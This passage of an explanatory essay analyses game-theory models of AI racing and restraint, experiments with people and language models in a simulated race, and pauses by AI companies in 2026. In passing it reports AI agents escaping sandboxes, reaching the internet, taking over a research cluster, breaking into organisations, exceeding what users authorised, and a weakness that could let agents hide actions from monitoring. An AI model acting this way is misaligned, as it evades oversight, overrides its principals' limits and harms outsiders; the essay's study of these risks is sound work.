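Firms use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not know how far ahead they are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each system stays hidden for a fixed time. Two firms might agree to pace themselves and threaten to race forever if either breaks the agreement, but a firm that breaks it gains an advantage before the other finds out. In the example, where safety advances at half the maximum speed, a year of secret racing gives that firm a lead worth half a year of full-speed work. The rival can never close that gap if both then race.

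How long a delay the agreement can survive depends on the risk. If firms discount future profits at 15% a year, the earlier numbers give these limits:

| Yearly risk beyond the safe level | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| **5%** | None |
| **6%** | 1.0 years |
| **8%** | 3.1 years |
| **10%** | 5.8 years |

Above 15%, pacing can survive any delay. Below 5%, firms will not pace themselves even if each can see everything the other does.

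Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators see their internal work. With an evaluator inside the company, a rival learns of cheating sooner, so the company gains less from it.

They assume that a hidden system creates neither profit nor danger until its release. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a counterexample, because an internal prototype did most of the damage. If hidden systems are dangerous, a developer that cheats faces the extra risk before it earns the extra profit, which makes cheating less attractive. But its rival also faces the danger, without knowing it.

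### Pausing with some chance of winning

Roussel and colleagues keep the winner-takes-all prize and still find cases where a state should pause alone. In their model, two states either race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A state that wins after pausing does not run this risk, but pausing makes it less likely to win. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe costs both states *C*.

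The 15% is the paper's own estimate, based on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest, with more than 2,700 respondents, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The paper, which has not been peer-reviewed, warns that such estimates are very uncertain.

Roussel and colleagues distinguish four possible outcomes. In Preemption, both states race, and in Safe Harmony, both pause. In Trust, either of these outcomes is stable, as in the trust dilemma of Katzke and Futerman. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

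The outcome depends on two thresholds for how much harm a catastrophe would do to each state. A state will pause if its rival does once the harm reaches the lower threshold, and will pause even if its rival races once it reaches the higher one. The table gives both thresholds, calculated from their formulas, for equal states and for a frontrunner that would win 88% of the time if both behaved alike. The calculations assume that the winner takes everything and that small differences in speed matter a lot.

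| | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Either of two equal states** | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| **Frontrunner** | Any *C* | *C* above 1.4 |
| **Laggard** | *C* above 3.6 | *C* above 16.4 |

Two equal states are in Preemption if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, in Trust if it is 1.6 to 8.9 times as bad, and in Safe Harmony if it is worse than that. With a clear frontrunner, the states are in Subversion if a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. If it is five times as bad, both states pause, because the frontrunner will pause whatever happens and the laggard is willing to join it.

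Pausing alone can benefit a state because it may still win, in which case the world gets a safe system. When two equal states compete and only one pauses, the pausing state still wins about 18% of the time, which lowers the total risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12.3%. This small reduction is worth a large loss of position if the catastrophe is bad enough.

The same feature makes the word "moratorium" misleading. When both states pause in the model of Roussel and colleagues, one of them still develops superintelligence, slowly and without any risk. In the LessWrong post, mutual restraint means that nobody builds it. With a 15% chance of doom, mutual restraint is stable in the post only if doom is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times in the model. Part of the difference is that states in the model give up much less by pausing.

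The exact thresholds also depend heavily on the inputs. If speed had half as much influence on who wins, the two thresholds for equal states would fall to 0.8 and 2.2. In the formulas, the 15% figure sets both the danger of racing and the speed a state gains by racing. If it were 5%, the threshold for joint pausing would rise to 2.9, but the threshold for pausing alone would fall to 5.2, because a state would lose less speed by being careful. The finding that there are two separate thresholds is more reliable than their values.

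Governments may not think a catastrophe would be that harmful. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. These show concern, but a government can set up an institute without giving up any of its lead.

### Laggards who gamble

In subversion, the frontrunner has paused, but the danger now comes from the laggard. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), examines when a lagging state will take such a gamble.

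In their model, two states gradually learn how a technology works. At any time, each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker but safer version, or wait. A state with enough knowledge can deploy it with no risk of disaster. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race without a disaster reduces the loser's payoff by less than that, and the size of this reduction measures what they call enmity.

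A laggard will deploy a dangerous system at once if it badly wants to avoid losing and has a reasonable chance of winning with what it already knows. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a system it understood better, so a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. But if enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little hope of winning even by cutting corners, it waits, and catching up then increases the danger. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to take extra risks to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Russia might.

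In this model, the risk of a shared disaster deters states if it is high enough. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states deploy the most powerful versions of their technology as long as the chance that this causes a disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, it can make sense for the laggard to wait, and above 20%, it can make sense for the leader too. Waiting helps because one of the states may learn how to use the technology safely before anyone causes a disaster.

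Safety research can therefore make the race more dangerous. If an improvement lowered the risk of the most powerful version from just above 17% to just below it, the laggard would start using that version. Larger improvements would eventually make the race safer.

Stafford and colleagues get the same main results when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, so rivalry can lead a state to risk its own safety too.

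Stafford and colleagues disagree with Fudenberg and Koh about how dangerous a laggard is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the more capable firm's position creates risk, so a laggard can develop at full speed without endangering anyone until it catches up. Stafford and colleagues instead make the risk depend on how well a state understands what it deploys, and a laggard may understand its system poorly. A leader considering pausing alone would need to know which model is closer to the truth. If a weaker system deployed carelessly could cause the catastrophe, the leader's pause would remove only part of the danger and might encourage the laggard to gamble.

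### The assumptions behind the disagreement

The size of a catastrophe can stop one side from joining a race only if that side lowers the total risk by pausing. The table compares what happens when the rival is already racing.

| Model | Risk if the actor races too | Risk if the actor holds back |
|---|---|---|
| ***The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*** | *p* | *p* |
| **Tan** | 1 − π | 1 − π |
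| **Roussel and colleagues, equal states** | 15% | 12.3% |
| **Fudenberg and Koh** | Set by the more capable firm | Lower for as long as the actor is in the lead |

In the first two models, as in the RAND model, the *m* from the earlier calculations is zero, so the size of the catastrophe can't keep an actor out of the race. In the other two it can, because holding back may lower the risk. The disagreement over deterrence is therefore partly about engineering, specifically whether the first uncontrolled system determines the outcome and whether a careful developer that slows down could still arrive first.

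Restraint also depends on how much winning is worth. Tan assumes that the follower gets almost nothing, which is why following looks so bad. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of a race to AGI could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, restraint becomes easier, as it does in the RAND model when the loser can adopt the technology. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, reducing the winner's advantage by 30% lowers the thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. In the LessWrong post, halving the value of winning from 10 to 5, with doom still costing 90, lowers the threshold for mutual restraint from 10% to about 5%. Leaders act on what they expect to win, so doubts about domination restrain only the leaders who share them.

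Tan's game also ends, in victory or ruin, as soon as one player deploys. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can slow down, see how the rival responds and speed up again, so a leader can try restraint without risking everything. Ordinary AI products are closer to the second case, since a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. But it can't recall a model it has released for anyone to download, and it couldn't withdraw a superintelligence that had escaped its control.

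The models also differ on whether rivals should see each other's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness helps because it exposes cheating sooner. Tan agrees that it helps early in a race, because a leader that knows its rival is years from deployment can take its time over safety. But near the end, a player that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing. Roussel and colleagues conjecture, based on an earlier model, that states will find it easier to pause if they are unsure who is ahead.

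These findings are compatible if inspectors can report whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing exactly how close it is to success. Its rivals need to know only the former. This would be difficult in practice, though, because a report that a company had broken the agreement would also reveal that it had moved ahead.

The models may also describe different stages of the same race. While companies keep releasing better AI systems and none can win outright, they are closer to the firms in Fudenberg and Koh, and a leader can slow down without losing much. If one more step could bring permanent dominance, they would be closer to the players in Tan, who don't dare wait. In that case, restraint would be easiest to establish early, when the danger is still small and leaders have the least evidence that they need it.

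## Restraint in experiments and in the industry's conduct in 2026

The models above describe what a rational player would do. Real people might hold back more because they dislike risk, or less because they hate losing. A laboratory game can test this by giving players a risk that falls only on themselves. Several AI companies provided a less tidy test in 2026, when they paused after their systems had got out of control.

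### A race with a private risk

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run an imaginary company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, with 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

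A player's risk of a setback was proportional to how often they chose Unsafe. Players who always chose it faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on their group. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. This was own harm, since a player who always chose Safe could not suffer a setback whatever the opponent did.

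The rules imply these average earnings for a player who makes the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Safe against a safe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| **60%** | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| **90%** | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10%, Unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player who must stick to one choice does best by matching the rival. This makes it a coordination game, even though unsafe players harm only themselves, because a safe player with an unsafe rival ends up with almost nothing.

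But players could change their choice from round to round. Against a rival who was always safe, one unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that single choice carried only a 10% risk of a setback, and it raised expected earnings from 59 to 99.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of the rules. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%.

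Players were no safer in the 90% group than in the 60% group, contrary to the preregistered prediction, even though being reckless leaves them much worse off at 90%. Two players who are always unsafe can each expect 27 units in the 60% group but only 7 in the 90% group.

The higher rate in the 10% group is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers added that group later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once a regression adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference could easily be due to chance.

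A general taste for risk didn't explain the players' choices in the race either. Beforehand, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a sure payment of 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70, and those who picked riskier gambles were no more reckless in the race.

The opponent's last move predicted a player's choice better. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had made an unsafe move. This fits the coordination game, but it doesn't prove that one player's recklessness caused the other's, because some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. The researchers had planned in advance to use a type of regression that allows for such differences between pairs. In that regression, the comparable effect was less than half as large and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

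The paper's title emphasises falling behind, but the evidence for its effect is even weaker. When both players had just moved safely, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is significant in only some versions of the analysis. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern tended to reverse. Fernández Domingos and Han describe all these findings about opponents and position as exploratory because they looked for them only after their original predictions had failed.

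### The same race played by language models

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the race to language models. The table shows how often five of them chose Unsafe, based on ten races for each model at each level of risk, with the human figures for comparison:

| Maximum risk | Humans | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5 nano |
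|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 64.0% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| **60%** | 55.8% | 70.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| **90%** | 56.4% | 62.6% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The three Gemini models chose more safely as the risk to themselves rose, while the two GPT models' choices hardly changed. Claude Opus 5 responded most strongly, choosing Unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4 nano came closest to the human averages but did not respond to its opponent as people did.

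These rates are weak evidence of how cautious a model is. When a prompt described the company's executive as daring instead of cautious, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17%. A low unsafe rate can therefore come from the wording of a prompt or from a miscalculation. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tested.

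### What a private risk leaves out

Both studies test whether players hold back to avoid harm to themselves, not to avoid a shared catastrophe. Making the setback hit both players would not be enough to simulate a shared catastrophe, because a safe player who loses the race has earned only about 5 units and would lose almost nothing. In a real catastrophe, the loser of the race would lose as much as the winner. The players also couldn't talk to each other or make an agreement, no bystanders could get hurt, and everyone saw the exact risk on screen.

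Economists and biologists have used games about climate change to study shared losses. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group €40. Over ten rounds, the group had to pay €120 into a common fund. If it fell short, its members might lose all the money they had kept. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk of this loss was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

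People responded to a shared danger once it was large and certain enough. But half the groups still failed when the chance of loss was 90%, even though each member would have kept €20 by paying a fair share and could expect at most €4 if the group fell short. Unlike these groups, AI developers are also in a race, and a developer that holds back has to give up a prize that a rival may take.

### Five cases of restraint

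In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held back some of their work without waiting for a law or an agreement.

On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model that did not meet its new security controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 18 August it said it had also stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. The pause covered the training that prepares the latest models for release, and the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the pause followed an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, and that OpenAI moved resources to safety.

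OpenAI announced a second pause after the escape of 20 September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. By 25 September the company had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* links the decision to that escape, but the Associated Press links it to the agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.

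OpenAI resumed frontier AI training on 1 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company first barred internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. One discovery was also useful to outsiders because it exposed a flaw in Brotli, a common data-compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems.

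It is unclear how secure OpenAI's systems were by then. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI says it has patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

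OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what users had authorised it to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

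Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the delay in September while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

| Case | Stated reason | How long | Harm it mainly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August** | A model escaped its sandbox | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | External, with some own harm |
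| **OpenAI, September** | An agent reached the internet | Until 1 October | External, with some own harm |
| **OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra** | The model exceeded its authority | Release dropped, with a successor in testing by December | Harm to customers and outsiders |
| **Anthropic, summer** | Security and alignment | Several weeks | External |
| **Meta, Muse** | Safety and security | Unclear | Unclear |

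None of these decisions appears to have depended on a rival doing the same, so they count as unilateral restraint. They also required little sacrifice. If a company is four months ahead, a two-week pause uses up roughly a tenth of its lead, and OpenAI's September pause was shorter than that. In the earlier model, *G* is what a developer gains by racing all the way to AGI. A brief pause gives up only a small part of *G*, so avoiding a modest harm to the developer is enough to justify it.

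A pause can even save time. In July, agents took over one of OpenAI's research clusters, and a company that keeps losing control of its computers will have trouble training anything. Jackson compares the use of AI to a marathon in which every accident gives the runner another bucket of stones to carry. A runner who stops briefly to put some down may finish sooner.

Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead" (slowing down only as much as an actor can without falling behind) from dropping out of the race and letting others pass. All the cases of restraint with a known length look like burning a lead. They are good evidence that companies will stop briefly to regain control of their systems, but weak evidence that any of them would give up first place.

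### Other reasons to pause

The incidents behind these pauses had mostly harmed outsiders, so pressure from regulators, customers or the public may explain the pauses better than self-protection does.

On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI in September.

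The timing doesn't show how much this mattered. The August pauses came before either inquiry was public, and each of OpenAI's pauses closely followed an escape, which suggests the company was reacting to the escapes. But companies often know about an inquiry before the public does, and after July any of them could have expected one.

Concern for customers explains the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra best. A business that gives an agent access to its files will not want one that ignores its instructions, so releasing the model could have lost OpenAI sales, whatever the company's views on safety. This concern explains the training pauses less well, since customers never see a training run. The company's reputation, its legal exposure and its need to control its own computers were all reasons to pause, and the public record doesn't show how much each one mattered.

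If outside pressure did most of the work, the pauses are evidence for liability and regulation more than for self-restraint.

### Restraint that depends on rivals

Companies have been much less willing to promise a long pause regardless of their competitors. Anthropic once came close by pledging to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, but a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

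The new rule resembles how the leading firm behaves in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where it slows down when its lead allows. A self-interested developer would also follow the rule if it thought its own withdrawal would hardly reduce the danger. But if two companies are level and both follow such a rule, neither will pause, however dangerous their models become.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed this problem on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of development, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to only the first of these without waiting for others. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment.

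The division makes sense for a self-interested company. Letting evaluators in is a small burden and barely affects who is ahead, while a company that slows down alone could fall behind. Players who don't trust each other behave the same way in a coordination game.

Fudenberg and Koh list Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk among the call's other supporters. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies. That objection deserves weight because an agreement to slow down can also keep new competitors out. A leading company's support for pacing is therefore poor evidence of how much it fears a catastrophe.

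### Washington and Beijing

President Donald Trump has refused to slow AI down. In September he said the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios, and at the end of the month he vowed never to "stifle" it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says his reason is that new guardrails might make the United States lose its lead.

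On 29 September he and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force. It could make companies more careful, but it doesn't require any of them to build more slowly.

China's government has described loss of control more explicitly. In 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged possible problems in controlling advanced AI. In September 2024 its national committee for cybersecurity standards published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The framework's list of future risks includes AI acquiring resources by itself, copying itself and trying to seize control from humans.

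Beijing has acknowledged this danger in writing, so it could in principle want mutual restraint. But Chinese companies have kept releasing stronger models, so Beijing's statements are better evidence that it would discuss the risk than that it would slow down on its own.

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" on AI during trade consultations in September. Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

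On 10 November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting, in Shenzhen, to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. According to The Straits Times, they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Bessent said the countries would go on competing and that their interests would not always coincide.

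These measures address a danger that both governments share, since each benefits if the other notices an escaped system sooner. Neither government has to slow its AI development to adopt them. Shared testing methods could still make restraint easier later, because governments that measure a danger the same way are less likely to disagree about its size.

### The most optimistic developer

That disagreement matters because developers act on the risk they perceive. If the true chance of catastrophe is 30% and a company estimates it at 1%, the company will act as if it were 1%. The experiments did not test this problem because every player knew the exact odds.

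A developer that overestimates the danger of a system and stays out does not stop one that underestimates it from going ahead, so their errors do not cancel out. Suppose the risks of building a system outweigh the benefits for everyone, but each developer has an independent 10% chance of misjudging the risk so badly that it builds the system anyway. The chance that at least one developer builds it is 10% with one developer, 41% with five and 65% with ten. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

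Real developers read the same research and hire from the same universities, so their errors are not independent. That makes the curse weaker than in the example, unless they all make the same optimistic mistake. A public accident can also correct many estimates at once. But the developer that decides when to launch will tend to be one of the least worried.

A company can also accept that AI is dangerous in general but make an exception for itself, as people often do. In a 1981 study by Ola Svenson, 88% of a group of American students rated themselves safer than the group's median driver.

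Suppose two equally careful companies each have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, but each believes its own risk is 10% and its rival's is 30%. If only one system will matter and each company has an even chance of building it, each will think that entering the race cuts the risk from 30% to 20%. The risk is actually 20% whoever wins. If both systems matter and they fail independently, the second company to enter adds 16 percentage points of risk, from 20% to 36%, but believes it adds only 7, from 30% to 37%.

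The history of the industry fits this pattern. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he distrusted Google with AI. Former OpenAI employees who wanted more attention to safety founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Each company added a competitor. Some may have been more careful than the companies they challenged, and they may have raised standards elsewhere. Their founders also had ordinary reasons to start a business, so it is hard to know how much they were motivated by the belief that they would develop AI more safely.

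Outside evaluators could test that belief by comparing how often each company's agents escape and how quickly its staff notice. Carlsmith goes further and thinks national law should forbid a company from taking a meaningful risk of killing everyone unless a neutral third party certifies that the company meets clear safety standards. Such a law would take the decision away from the most optimistic company, but the most optimistic government could still let its companies go ahead.
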